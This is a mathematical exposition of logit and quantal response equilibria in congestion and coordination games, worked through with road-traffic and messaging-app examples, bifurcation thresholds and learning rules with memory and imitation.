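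The weighted average also shows what counts as a high intensity. At k = 4 the two weights are equal, so the equilibrium is roughly halfway between one half and the Nash share, whatever the value of b. The equilibrium reaches the halfway point at k ≈ 4.13 when b = 0.2 and at k ≈ 4.31 when b = 0.05.

### Why the last steps towards Nash are slow

The equilibrium covers half the distance by k = 4.13, but moving the share from 0.25 to 0.21 takes a sixfold increase in k, from 22 to 132.5. Reaching 0.201 takes a k of about 1,380.

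This happens because, close to the Nash share, almost four times as many drivers must still choose the wide road as the narrow one, but the difference in delay is close to zero. At x = 0.25, a difference of 2.5 minutes produces odds of 3 to 1. At x = 0.21, a difference of half a minute must produce odds of 3.76 to 1, so the intensity must be six times as high. By the large-k approximation, the distance from Nash is roughly proportional to 1/k, so halving it takes about twice the intensity.

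The final approach to Nash is even slower when the Nash share is closer to zero, because the odds at that share are further from even. To bring the equilibrium within one percentage point of Nash, k must be about 36 if b = 0.4, 132 if b = 0.2 and 275 if b = 0.05.

But these last steps save drivers very little time. The average delay on the two roads is 8 + 50(x − 0.2)² minutes, so the excess over the Nash average is proportional to the square of the distance from the Nash share, x = 0.2. The excess is 3.1 minutes at x = 0.45, 7.5 seconds at x = 0.25 (five percentage points from the Nash share) and 0.3 seconds at x = 0.21.

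### An explicit solution

Gavin and colleagues found a way to write the equilibrium as a formula for x. It starts from the logit condition in its original form, x = 1/(1 + exp(k(x − b))). Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

x + x · exp(kx) · exp(−kb) = 1

Now write r for exp(kb) and multiply everything by kr:

kx · exp(kx) + r · kx = kr

The unknown x appears only in the product kx. Mező and Baricz (2014), in *On the generalization of the Lambert W function*, had studied equations of this form. They define the r-Lambert function W_r as the inverse of y · exp(y) + ry. In other words, W_r(z) is the number y for which y · exp(y) + ry = z. The equilibrium is therefore

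x = W_r(kr)/k, with r = exp(kb)

For k = 5 and b = 0.2, r is exp(1), or 2.718, and kr is 13.59. The function's value is then 1.681, and dividing it by 5 gives 0.336 again.

When r = 0, W_r is the ordinary Lambert function. Mező and Baricz needed the extra term to estimate the number of ways to divide a large set into groups when r particular members must all be in different groups.

The formula still requires numerical work, because a computer has to search for the value of W_r too. Mező wrote a C program to do this. When k and b are rational and b is not one half, x cannot be written exactly using powers and roots. If x were a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, then (1 − x)/x would be one too, and so would its logarithm, which equals k(x − b). The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem rules this out unless the logarithm is zero. Mező and Baricz use the same theorem to show that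 many values of their function are not roots of such polynomials.

Halving the interval is simpler and often safer when only a single numerical answer is needed. Standard computer arithmetic can't store r once kb exceeds about 709, but the logarithmic form of the condition avoids such large numbers. The plots of Gavin and colleagues have gaps where their numerical methods reached their limits.

The r-Lambert function is useful here mainly because mathematicians have already proved useful facts about it. Mező and Baricz show that W_r has a single value for every argument when r is greater than 1/e², or about 0.135. The slope of y · exp(y) + ry is exp(y)(1 + y) + r, and exp(y)(1 + y) is never lower than −1/e², so the slope is always positive for such r. In a congestion game, r = exp(kb) is greater than 1, so the equilibrium is unique. For r between zero and 1/e² there can be up to three solutions,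 and Gavin and colleagues use this to count the equilibria of coordination games.

The small-k approximation also follows from the function's power series, whose first two terms are z/(1 + r) − z²/(1 + r)³. Substituting kr for z, dividing by k and keeping terms up to first order in k gives 1/2 − (k/4)(1/2 − b).

In a footnote, Gavin and colleagues argue that the equilibrium tends to a Nash equilibrium as k grows, using Mező and Baricz's formula for W_r at large arguments. That formula assumes that r is fixed, but here r grows exponentially with k, so the formula does not strictly apply. Their main proof avoids this difficulty by taking logarithms of the equilibrium condition and dividing by k.

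Gavin and colleagues also saw in simulations that the equilibrium moves monotonically towards Nash, but they left a proof to future work. Monotonicity doesn't follow from the fact that W_r is increasing, because a rise in k changes r, the argument kr and the divisor k at the same time. Differentiating the original condition avoids this problem, and Bielawski and colleagues had proved monotonicity for congestion games this way two years earlier. Their proof doesn't carry over directly to coordination games, where the denominator of the derivative can be negative.

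### When the Nash share is one half

If b = 1/2, the two roads are equally wide. An even split then makes both sides of the condition zero for every k, so the equilibrium does not move. Drivers who hardly notice delays split evenly because they choose almost at random, while those who notice every second do so because neither road is quicker. The intensity of choice still affects how strongly drivers react if the split becomes uneven, and so whether the population returns to the equilibrium.

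In this case, the equilibrium share contains no information about k, and the formula for k becomes zero divided by zero. Estimates of k are also unreliable when b is close to one half. If b = 0.48, the equilibrium share falls only from 50% to 48% as k rises from zero to infinity. A share of 49% corresponds to k = 4, but 49.5% corresponds to k = 1.3 and 48.5% to k = 12. An error of half a percentage point in the observed share can therefore change the estimate of k by a factor of three, so roads of very different widths are much better for measuring the intensity of choice.

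## When does the equilibrium not lie between one half and Nash?

In a coordination game, no logit equilibrium lies between one half and the interior Nash share. Suppose two messaging apps compete, and a share x of people use the first. It gives each of its users a payoff of x, while the second gives each of its users (2/3)(1 − x). The payoff gap is (5/3)(x − 0.4), so b is 0.4, and k is 5/3 times the individual intensity λ. The equilibrium condition is the one for congestion games with one sign reversed:

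ln(x/(1 − x)) = k(x − b)

When x is between 0.4 and 0.5, the left side is negative because fewer than half of people use the first app, and the right side is positive because that app has the higher payoff. At exactly 0.4 or 0.5, one side is zero and the other is not. So every equilibrium is below 0.4 or above 0.5.

In equilibrium, an option with fewer than half of the users must have the lower payoff. The narrow road has the lower payoff when its share is above b, whereas an app has the lower payoff when its share is below b. A minority app can therefore be in equilibrium only at a share below b.

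### One equilibrium, then three

As before, it is easier to choose x and calculate the intensity that produces it, which is now k = ln(x/(1 − x))/(x − b). The table gives the equilibria for b = 0.4 at several values of k.

| k | Lower equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Upper equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | none | none | 0.600 |
| 4.39 | none | none | 0.900 |
| 6.89 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.982 |
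| 7.32 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.987 |
| 8.47 | 0.048 | 0.300 | 0.993 |
| 12.38 | 0.008 | 0.350 | 0.999 |

At k = 0 the population splits evenly. As k rises, this equilibrium moves away from b and towards 1, the state in which everybody uses the first app. The formula gives a k that rises steadily from zero to infinity as x goes from one half to 1, so there is exactly one equilibrium above one half for every positive k.

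This path approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium. Risk-dominant here means that the first app is the better choice for someone who expects others to split evenly, since its payoff is then 0.5 and the second app's is 0.33. Osawa credits Turocy (2005) with proving generally that the path from the even split leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two coordination games.

The risk-dominant equilibrium need not be the one people would prefer. Suppose everybody, whichever app they use, also gains 1 − x, perhaps because the second app pays for a public service. Each person then gets 5/3 if all use the second app but only 1 if all use the first. The payoff gap between the apps has not changed, so the logit equilibria stay the same and the path still leads to the first app.

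Below b, the formula for k behaves differently. It gives very high values both when x is close to zero and when x is close to b, with a minimum in between. Setting the derivative to zero shows that at the minimum

k = 1/(x(1 − x)) and b = x + x(1 − x) ln((1 − x)/x)

The expression for b rises steadily from zero to one half as x does, so k has exactly one minimum for each b below one half. For b = 0.4, the minimum is k = 6.89, at x = 0.176. Below that intensity there is no equilibrium under 0.4, and above it there are two. As k rises, one falls towards zero and the other rises towards 0.4.

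The middle equilibrium therefore approaches the interior Nash share from the side away from one half. When k is large, it is approximately b − (1/k) ln((1 − b)/b), which is the approximation for congestion games with the correction subtracted instead of added. At k = 24.5 this gives 0.383, and the exact share is 0.38. In the bifurcation diagrams of Cianfanelli and Como, which plot the equilibria of such games against the noise level, the middle equilibrium is the only one of the three that is not attracting.

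### The threshold for several equilibria

Gavin and colleagues proved how many logit equilibria each type of two-strategy game has. Congestion games and games with a dominant strategy have one at every intensity. A coordination game with b different from one half has one below a threshold intensity, two at the threshold and three above it. Gavin and colleagues define this threshold implicitly through the Lambert function. The two formulas above give it more directly, since one can choose x and compute both k and b.

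| Interior Nash share b | Threshold k |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.49 | 4.42 |
| 0.45 | 5.49 |
| 0.40 | 6.89 |
| 0.30 | 11.0 |
| 0.20 | 19.6 |

The more one app is favoured, the more sharply people must respond before the other can keep a population of its own.

The symmetric game, with b = 1/2, loses uniqueness differently. The even split is an equilibrium at every intensity. It is the only one up to and including k = 4, and above that two more branch off from it in opposite directions (a pitchfork bifurcation). At k = 4.04, one per cent above the threshold, the new equilibria are at 41.5% and 58.5%.

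If b is not one half, the new equilibria appear away from the existing one, in a fold (or saddle-node) bifurcation. At b = 0.49, for example, the new pair appears at 34.6%, while the existing equilibrium is at 79.1%. By Gavin and colleagues' own theorem, only the symmetric game has a pitchfork bifurcation, although they describe coordination games in general as having one.

Cianfanelli and Como plot both cases for apps with payoffs x and γ(1 − x). With γ = 1 the game is symmetric, and the fork is at a noise level 1/λ of 0.5. With γ = 2 the second app is favoured, and the fold is at 0.32. They also prove that a population game with any number of strategies has only one logit equilibrium if the noise is high enough, and an attracting one close to every strict Nash equilibrium (where anybody who switched would lose) if the noise is low enough. A game with two strict Nash equilibria must therefore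 go from one logit equilibrium to several as the noise falls.

A fold can give a temporary change in k a lasting effect. Suppose that k is 7.32 and the first app is stuck at 10% of users. If people become less responsive for a while and k drops below 6.89, the lower equilibrium disappears and the population can settle only at the upper one. When k returns to 7.32, the first app has 98.7% of users and keeps them. Osawa cites 2023 work by Leonardos and colleagues that proposes this as a way to move a population away from an inferior technology.

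### Dominant strategies

When one strategy dominates, the equilibrium still lies between one half and Nash, but the Nash share is 0 or 1. With the 12-minute detour on the narrow road, the condition is ln((1 − x)/x) = k(x + 0.04), as if b were −0.04. The right side is positive for every x, so fewer than half of drivers take the narrow road, and their share falls towards zero as k rises. It is 10% at k = 15.7 and 1% at k = 92. Once the road is nearly empty, its share shrinks exponentially, roughly in proportion to exp(−0.04k), whereas the distance from an interior Nash share shrinks only like 1/k. There is a single equilibrium even if the dominant strategy gets better as more people use it. More than half of people must use that strategy in any equilibrium, and, as with the apps, each intensity produces only one equilibrium in that range.

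### Other kinds of noise

The location result for congestion games also holds for every regular choice rule. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey defined such rules in 2005 by four properties, which Golman restates in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011). Under such a rule, every option has a positive probability, the probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs, an option becomes more likely when its payoff rises, and a better option is more likely than a worse one.

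If the choice rule is smooth and a majority chooses the better option, that is enough to place the equilibrium between one half and Nash, because together these conditions force an even split when the delays are equal. If raising an option's payoff also makes people more likely to choose it, the equilibrium is unique. The requirement that every option has a positive probability matters when a strategy is dominated, since without it the slower road might go unused.

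Regular choice does not keep every player between one half and Nash when the game has two separate roles. Golman reports an example from Goeree and colleagues in which a row player chooses up or down and a column player chooses left or right. The row player gets 9 for up and left, 1 for down and right, and −1 otherwise. The column player gets −1 when the row player wins and 1 when the row player loses. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses up half the time and the column player chooses left one time in six. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, the column player chooses left with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. But the row player chooses up more than half the time, which is outside the range because the row player's Nash probability is itself one half.

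To see why, suppose that the row player chose up half the time or less. Left would then give the column player at least as high a payoff as right, so the column player would choose it at least half the time. But up gives the row player a higher payoff whenever the probability of left is above 1/6, so the row player would choose up more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. With logit choice and λ = 0.5, the row player chooses up 77% of the time and the column player chooses left 37% of the time. As λ goes from zero to infinity, the row player's probability of choosing up rises from one half and then returns to it.

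### Biased noise

Some choice rules favour one option even when the payoffs are equal. Suppose that a share q of drivers, rather than half, takes the narrow road when the delays are equal, and that fewer drivers take it as it gets slower relative to the other road. The equilibrium then lies between q and b, by the same sign comparisons as before with q in place of one half.

For example, navigation devices might suggest the wide road by default, so that only 10% of drivers take the narrow road when the delays are equal. If the default multiplies the logit odds by a constant, 13.4% of drivers take the narrow road in equilibrium at k = 5. This is below the Nash share of 20%, and it rises towards the Nash share as k increases. If 20% of drivers took the narrow road when the delays are equal, the equilibrium would equal the Nash share at every k.

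*A Generalization of Quantal Response Equilibrium via Perturbed Utility* (2021) describes preferences that can produce such a bias. People in this model like to randomise, and the entropy term for each option can have its own weight. If the weight for the narrow road is twice that for the wide road, a driver who faces equal delays takes the narrow road with probability 45%. The heavier weight lowers the probability because −y ln y, the entropy term for an option with probability y, is highest when y is about 37%. Multiplying both weights by the same number changes how sharply drivers respond to delays but leaves q at 45%, so the equilibrium lies between 20% and 45%.

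A fixed preference measured in minutes, by contrast, affects choices more as λ rises. Suppose every driver dislikes the narrow road as much as five extra minutes of delay. At high λ, almost every driver avoids it when the two roads are equally quick, so q falls towards zero. With N = 50, the equilibrium is the logit equilibrium of a game with b = 0.1. As k rises, it falls from one half, passes the original Nash share of 0.2 at k = 13.9 and continues towards 0.1. Whether a population overshoots Nash may therefore depend on whether the analyst has left out something people care about.

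### People who differ in intensity

Real drivers probably don't all have the same λ. Golman models such a population with a representative agent, whose choice probabilities are the average of everybody's. If everybody's choice rule has the same one of the four regularity properties, the average has it too. A population with different λs on two roads therefore still has a single equilibrium between one half and Nash.

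However, an average of logit rules with different intensities is not itself a logit rule. Suppose that half of drivers have λ = 0.02 per minute and the rest have λ = 0.4. With N = 50, their values of k are 1 and 20. In equilibrium, 47.5% of the less responsive drivers and 12.2% of the more responsive ones take the narrow road, which is 29.9% of all drivers. An analyst who assumed a single intensity would infer λ = 0.173 from this overall share, although the average intensity is 0.21.

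Golman (2012) proves in *Homogeneity bias in models of discrete choice with bounded rationality* that this error is always downward for logit and many similar rules, so people look less rational than they are on average. With two options, this happens because, for a given delay, the logit share of drivers taking the quicker road rises more and more slowly as λ increases. Drivers with above-average λ therefore raise that share by less than drivers with below-average λ lower it.

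The estimate also changes with the game. If traffic doubles, 26.6% of drivers in the mixed population take the narrow road, while the single-intensity model with λ = 0.173 predicts 26.0%. The error is small here, but fitting the model to the new data would give λ = 0.153, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that drivers had become less careful.

Golman also shows that we cannot tell from choices between two options whether people differ, because some distribution of shocks, identical and independent across the two roads, always reproduces the mixed population's average choices. With four or more options, no such distribution reproduces them if people's shocks differ in a way that affects choices.

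In a symmetric coordination game, the slope of the population's response at the point where half the population plays each strategy is the average intensity k divided by 4, so two new equilibria appear once the average exceeds 4. If half the population has k = 1 and the other half has k = 9, the average is 5 and there are three equilibria, even though there would be only one if everyone had k = 1.

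### People who see only a few others

So far, everybody has known the true population state. In Osawa's sampling logit equilibrium, each person instead observes n others chosen at random, estimates the population state from their behaviour, and applies the logit rule to that estimate.

On the two roads with k = 5, a driver who observes one other driver sees the narrow road with either 0% or 100% of the traffic. The logit rule then gives a probability of taking that road of 73.1% or 1.8%. In equilibrium

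x = 0.731(1 − x) + 0.018x

which gives x = 0.427. If drivers observe two others, the share is 37.4%, and with five it is 35.3%. With very large samples it approaches the ordinary logit equilibrium of 33.6%.

Sampling errors raise the worse option's share, an effect Osawa calls a variance premium. The logit curve bends upwards where an option's probability is below one half, so an error that makes the slower road look better adds more to its share than an equal error in the other direction removes. Osawa proves that when samples are large and the noise is low, this pushes the equilibrium of a congestion game further from Nash, towards one half. In a coordination game, it pushes the middle equilibrium further from Nash, away from one half.

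If samples are small, even the location result can fail. Suppose that drivers observe two others and respond very sharply. If b is 0.2 or 0.4, seeing one driver on the narrow road makes it look too crowded, because the estimate is then at least 50%. Drivers take the narrow road only if both of the others were on the wide one, so x = (1 − x)², and x is 0.382. For b = 0.2, this is far above the Nash share, and no increase in intensity can bring the population closer. For b = 0.4, the equilibrium lies between one half and the Nash share at low intensities but falls below the Nash share at a k of about 24.

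Small samples can also remove the extra equilibria of a coordination game. Osawa proves that there is a single equilibrium at every intensity exactly when b is at most 1/n, and that this equilibrium approaches the risk-dominant state as the noise vanishes. Under this condition, people who see even one user of the favoured app find it at least as good as the other, so the population cannot stay on the rival app just because people never see an alternative. In the example with b = 0.4, there is one equilibrium at every intensity if people observe one or two others. If they observe three or more, there are three equilibria at high intensities, as with full information.

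### Three roads

With more than two options, the share of one option can move away from its Nash value and then return as the intensity of choice rises, even in a congestion game with ordinary logit choice. Suppose 30 thousand cars divide between three roads, and each thousand cars on a road adds 1 minute of delay on the wide road, 5/3 minutes on the middle road and 5 minutes on the narrow one. At the Nash equilibrium, all delays are equal, so the shares are inversely proportional to these slopes: 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9. At zero intensity, each road has 1/3 of the traffic. The middle road therefore has the same share at both extremes, but not in between. The table uses k = λN.

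| k | Wide road | Middle road | Narrow road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 42.4% | 35.8% | 21.8% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 34.7% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 34.1% | 13.3% |
| Nash | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

When traffic is split evenly, the delays are 10 minutes on the wide road, 16.7 on the middle road and 50 on the narrow one. As drivers begin to respond to delays, they mainly leave the narrow road, and some of them move to the middle road because it is much quicker. At higher intensities, the smaller difference between the middle and wide roads matters more, and the middle road loses drivers to the wide one. The middle road's share peaks at 35.8%, when k is about 1.

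The ranking of the roads still holds, since a quicker road always has more traffic than a slower one. The population also still moves steadily towards Nash as the intensity rises, if one measures the distance by the potential rather than by each road's share. The equilibrium at intensity k minimises kC + E, where C is the congestion part and E is the entropy part. At any two intensities, each equilibrium therefore gives a value of kC + E at its own intensity that is no higher than the other equilibrium would give. Adding the two inequalities cancels E and shows that C cannot be higher at the higher intensity. On the three roads, C = (x₁² + (5/3)x₂² + 5x₃²)/2, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares of the wide, middle and narrow roads. It falls from 0.426 at the even split to 0.315 at k = 1 and 0.278 at Nash.

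The equilibrium is also still unique. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) gives two general conditions for uniqueness when payoffs are linear in the shares. The first applies to any such game and requires that λK < 2, where K is the largest factor by which a shift in the shares is multiplied to give the change in relative payoffs. The logit rule changes the shares by at most λ/2 times the change in payoffs, so the response is a contraction when λK is below 2. Earlier proofs used λ instead of λ/2 and so covered only half the range.

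With two options, Wang's first condition becomes k < 4, the same limit as in the contraction argument for the two roads. No general condition of this kind could allow a higher k, because the symmetric coordination game has three equilibria whenever k exceeds 4. But the condition does not depend on any fixed advantage of one option, so it can be much stricter than necessary. With b = 0.4, the equilibrium is unique up to k = 6.89. On the three roads, the condition holds only for k below 0.53.

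Wang's second condition guarantees that the three roads have a unique equilibrium at every intensity λ. It applies when, for any two options, the share of each has the same effect on the other's payoff, and here both effects are zero. The equilibrium is then unique if no shift of people between options raises the payoffs of the options they join relative to those they leave. On congested roads, any shift lowers the payoffs of the roads people join relative to those they leave.

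Cianfanelli and Como prove uniqueness for parallel roads under conditions that Wang's second result does not cover. Delays in their model need not be linear, and groups of drivers, such as car and lorry drivers, can have different costs on the same road. They require only that each group's cost on a road never falls as the weighted total traffic on that road rises.

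## What do discounting and imitation change?

So far, drivers have responded only to the most recent delays. Real commuters also remember earlier delays and notice what other people do. Memory can move the equilibrium a long way, but only if drivers add up past delays; averaging them leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

### Adding up past delays

Suppose each driver keeps a running total of the delays on each of the two roads. Every morning the driver forgets a share σ of both totals and then adds yesterday's delays. A delay of 10 minutes counts as 10 minutes the next day, 10(1 − σ) the day after, and 10(1 − σ)² the day after that. The discount factor σ is 0 for drivers who remember everything and 1 for drivers who remember only yesterday.

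The logit rule uses only the difference between the totals. Write D(n) for the narrow road's total minus the wide road's on the morning of day n. The cost gap on that day is N(x(n) − b), so the next morning's difference is

D(n+1) = (1 − σ)D(n) + N(x(n) − b)

Under the logit rule, the log odds of choosing the wide road are λD. Multiplying the equation by λ gives

ln((1 − x(n+1))/x(n+1)) = (1 − σ) ln((1 − x(n))/x(n)) + a(x(n) − b)

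Past delays no longer appear in this equation, because today's share already reflects everything that drivers remember. Taking exponentials and solving for tomorrow's share, with x for today's, gives

x(n+1) = x^(1−σ) / (x^(1−σ) + (1 − x)^(1−σ) exp(a(x − b)))

Bielawski and colleagues call this rule simplified experience-weighted attraction, after a larger model by the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho. In their preprint, Bielawski and colleagues derive the rule from multiplicative weights, an algorithm in which each road starts with a weight of 1 and loses a fixed fraction ε of its current weight for every minute of delay. Drivers choose roads in proportion to the weights. This is the logit rule with λ = ln(1/(1 − ε)), so when λ = 0.1, a minute of delay reduces a road's weight by 9.5%. Raising each weight to the power 1 − σ before subtracting the next day's loss adds forgetting.

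For example, let a = 5 and σ = 0.5, and start from an even split with no history. The narrow road is 15 minutes slower on the first day, so 18.2% of drivers take it on the second, when it is 0.9 minutes quicker than the wide road. Drivers without memory would then take it slightly more than half the time, but drivers with σ = 0.5 still remember 7.5 of the 15 minutes. The narrow road therefore remains 6.6 minutes worse in their comparison, and 34.0% of them take it. The next shares are 26.3%, 30.4% and 28.2%, converging to 29.0%.

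### Forgetting moves the equilibrium towards one half

At a rest point, tomorrow's share equals today's. The equation for the log odds then becomes

σ ln((1 − x)/x) = a(x − b)

Dividing by σ gives the logit equilibrium condition with k = a/σ. Everything that follows from that condition still applies, so the equilibrium lies between one half and the Nash equilibrium. More forgetting lowers k and moves the equilibrium closer to one half.

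The reason is that a constant delay of c minutes accumulates to

c + (1 − σ)c + (1 − σ)²c + … = c/σ

If drivers forget half of their totals every day, a road that is always 4.5 minutes slower ends up 9 minutes behind in those totals. Drivers respond to the 9 minutes, so they seem twice as sensitive to the daily delay as drivers without memory. The table shows the equilibrium for a = 5, N = 50 and b = 0.2.

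| σ | k | Narrow road's share | Daily gap (minutes) | Accumulated gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 33.6% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 29.0% | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 25.4% | 2.7 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 22.5% | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| 0 | infinite | 20.0% | 0 | 13.9 |

In the virtual payoffs, the bonus for an unpopular road has the factor σ/λ instead of 1/λ, so it shrinks to zero as memory becomes perfect.

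The same formula for k holds in coordination games, where memory can create additional equilibria. With two messaging apps and b = 0.4, there are three equilibria once k exceeds 6.89. If a = 5, there is only one equilibrium when people have no memory, but there are three when they forget less than about 73% of their totals each period. A population with a longer memory can therefore stay with the less favoured app.

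### Perfect memory and Nash equilibrium

At σ = 0, the rule is multiplicative weights without discounting, and its only rest point with traffic on both roads is exactly the Nash share, whatever the intensity of choice. Because the totals are not discounted, their difference stays constant only if the daily gap is zero.

Starting from an even split with a = 5, the accumulated gap is 15 minutes after the first day. The narrow road is then quicker by 0.9 minutes on the second day and 0.2 minutes on the third, and the gap settles at 13.9 minutes. Both roads now take 8 minutes, but the accumulated gap still makes drivers less likely to choose the narrow one. At λ = 0.1, the odds against choosing it are exp(1.39), or 4 to 1, which is the Nash split.

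Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, use this to answer an objection to Nash equilibrium. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1973 that when two options have equal payoffs, nobody has a reason to choose them in the proportions that keep the payoffs equal. In Li and colleagues' model, the delays that drivers remember from before the equilibrium give them a reason. Li and colleagues prove convergence to the Wardrop equilibrium for a broad class of road networks, provided that drivers don't respond too sharply to each day's delays.

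Drivers with perfect memory can also abandon a road. In an example from Li and colleagues, three units of traffic divide among three roads that cost x₁, x₂ + 1 and x₃ + 2.25, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of traffic on each. The Nash equilibrium puts two units on the first road, one on the second and none on the third, which would cost 2.25 when the others cost 2. The accumulated difference grows by 0.25 each day without limit, so the third road's share tends to zero.

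The result still roughly holds if drivers forget a little. With σ = 0.01 and a = 5, k is 500 and the narrow road's equilibrium share is 20.3%. Li and colleagues also let each new day count for less than the one before, as it might for drivers settling into a habit. The population still reaches the Wardrop equilibrium if the weights of successive days fall like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because their sum is infinite. If the weights fall like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, drivers stop learning too soon and generally end up at a different split between the roads.

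### Adding or averaging

Suppose drivers keep a running average of past delays instead of a total. Each morning they give yesterday's gap a weight of σ and the old average a weight of 1 − σ. A constant gap of c minutes then averages c minutes, whatever σ is, so the equilibrium condition is the original one with k = a. For a = 5, the equilibrium stays at 33.6% however long drivers remember past delays.

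Li and colleagues note that averaging had been the standard assumption in transport research since Joel Horowitz's work in 1984, and that models that use it come to rest at the stochastic user equilibrium. This holds for any weights that add up to one.

A driver who adds up delays with intensity λ behaves exactly like one who averages them with intensity λ/σ, so the two rules differ algebraically only in the meaning of λ. The claim that forgetting moves the equilibrium towards one half therefore assumes that λ, measured per accumulated minute, stays fixed as σ changes. If λ is fixed per average minute, forgetting affects only the path to the equilibrium. We can infer k from an equilibrium share, but not whether drivers add up or average their delays.

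Whether adding or averaging past delays is more plausible depends on where the noise comes from. If drivers add up past delays, a road that was a minute slower every day for ten days counts as much as one that was ten minutes slower yesterday, apart from forgetting, and the random shock is the same size in both cases. Adding could describe a growing dislike of a road, but a driver who wants to predict today's delay would use an average.

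Horowitz also considered drivers whose errors accumulate along with the delays. Suppose a driver misjudges each day's gap by an independent random amount and keeps the errors in the total. The errors partly cancel, so the accumulated gap grows faster than the typical accumulated error. Sensitivity is √((2 − σ)/σ) times that of drivers without memory, whether drivers add or average, because both operations treat delays and errors alike. At σ = 0.5 the factor is 1.73. With a = 5, k would be roughly 8.7, compared with 5 for averaging and 10 for adding when errors do not accumulate. This value is approximate because a sum of Gumbel errors is not Gumbel.

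### Camerer and Ho's full model

According to *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), Camerer and Ho proposed experience-weighted attraction in 1999 as a hybrid of two theories, one in which people repeat what has worked and another in which they form beliefs about others and respond to those beliefs. Each option has an attraction, Q, which the logit rule turns into a choice probability. A parameter κ determines how past payoffs enter the attraction, from averaging at κ = 0 to adding at κ = 1.

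The model also keeps a measure of experience, E, which grows as play goes on:

E(n+1) = (1 − σ)(1 − κ)E(n) + 1

Q(n+1) = ((1 − σ)E(n)Q(n) + latest payoff)/E(n+1)

The more experience a player has, the less the latest payoff matters. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer let experience settle at its long-run value of 1/(1 − (1 − σ)(1 − κ)). The latest payoff then enters with the weight 1 − (1 − σ)(1 − κ), which equals σ + κ(1 − σ). At rest, a constant payoff therefore produces an attraction of (σ + κ(1 − σ))/σ times that payoff, and the effective intensity is

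k = a(1 + κ(1 − σ)/σ)

Setting κ = 1 gives k = a/σ, and setting κ = 0 gives k = a. For a = 5 and σ = 0.5, κ = 0.5 gives k = 7.5 and an equilibrium share of 30.8%. As σ falls to zero, k grows without limit for every positive κ, so the equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium unless people average exactly (κ = 0). Galla and Farmer chose κ = 1 for their analysis, and Bielawski and colleagues adopted the same value.

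Bielawski and colleagues also simplify what drivers learn. In the full model, a parameter δ gives the weight of payoffs that a player would have received from options not taken. The simplified rule sets it to 1, so drivers learn the delays on both roads every day. This matters for the result about perfect memory. Suppose instead that δ = 0 and that drivers add up only the delays they personally experience, over many days between changes of mind. A rarely used road then accumulates delay slowly and looks better than it is. With σ = 0, the totals grow at the same rate when

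x × 0.8Nx = (1 − x) × 0.2N(1 − x)

The solution is x = 1/3, well above the Nash share of 0.2. The narrow road takes 13.3 minutes and the wide road 6.7, but drivers use the wide road twice as often, so each road's total grows by 4.4 minutes a day. In *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games*, Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos discuss a learning rule that corrects this bias by dividing each experienced delay by the probability of choosing that road.

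### Continuous time

Coucheney and colleagues study players who update continuously. Each option's score rises at a rate equal to its current payoff and decays at a rate T, the continuous counterpart of σ. For the two roads, the log odds L of choosing the wide road follow

dL/dt = a(x − b) − TL

Since L = ln((1 − x)/x), this is the same as

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(a(x − b) − T ln((1 − x)/x))

With traffic on both roads, the share stops changing when the last bracket is zero, which is the logit condition with k = a/T. Coucheney and colleagues prove that in any finite game, the rest points are quantal response equilibria when T is positive and Nash equilibria when T = 0, if options nobody uses are ignored. They also point out that the intensity of choice multiplies only the payoff term, while the discount rate multiplies only the remaining term, which doesn't depend on the game.

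In one example, a two-player game with two pure Nash equilibria, longer memory produces a pitchfork bifurcation when T falls to about 0.935. A higher intensity of choice produces the same bifurcation in the symmetric coordination game.

At T = 0, the equation is the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average payoff. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) likewise lists the replicator dynamic as a limit of experience-weighted attraction with infinite memory. The equation comes from evolutionary biology, where it describes reproduction, but it can also describe people copying each other.

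### Popularity as a substitute for memory

The simplified rule can also describe agents who remember only the previous period. The factor x^(1−σ) makes agents more likely to choose an option the more popular it already is, so 1 − σ is an imitation weight.

At σ = 0, a driver picks another driver at random and considers taking the same road. The driver accepts with probability exp(−λ × that road's delay), and otherwise picks someone else and tries again. The probability of choosing the narrow road is therefore proportional to x times exp(−λ × its delay), which is the simplified rule without discounting. This imitative version of the logit rule produces the same path as perfect memory because a road's popularity is a record of its past delays.

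The equilibrium moves because of imitation. Suppose the population is at the Nash share. Both roads then take 8 minutes, so delay gives drivers no reason to prefer either.

- At σ = 0, the roads have weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so drivers reproduce the Nash split.
- At σ = 0.5, the weights are the square roots, 0.447 and 0.894, and a third of drivers take the narrow road.
- At σ = 1, popularity doesn't count and half of them take it.

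Partial imitation thus makes the split more even whenever delays are equal, and only a slower narrow road can offset this.

For any σ below 1, two further rest points appear at x = 0 and x = 1, because when nobody uses a road, there is nobody to copy. These states seem impossible under the memory interpretation, since no finite history of delays leads to a probability of exactly zero. They are natural under imitation, for example when a new road opens and nobody has tried it yet.

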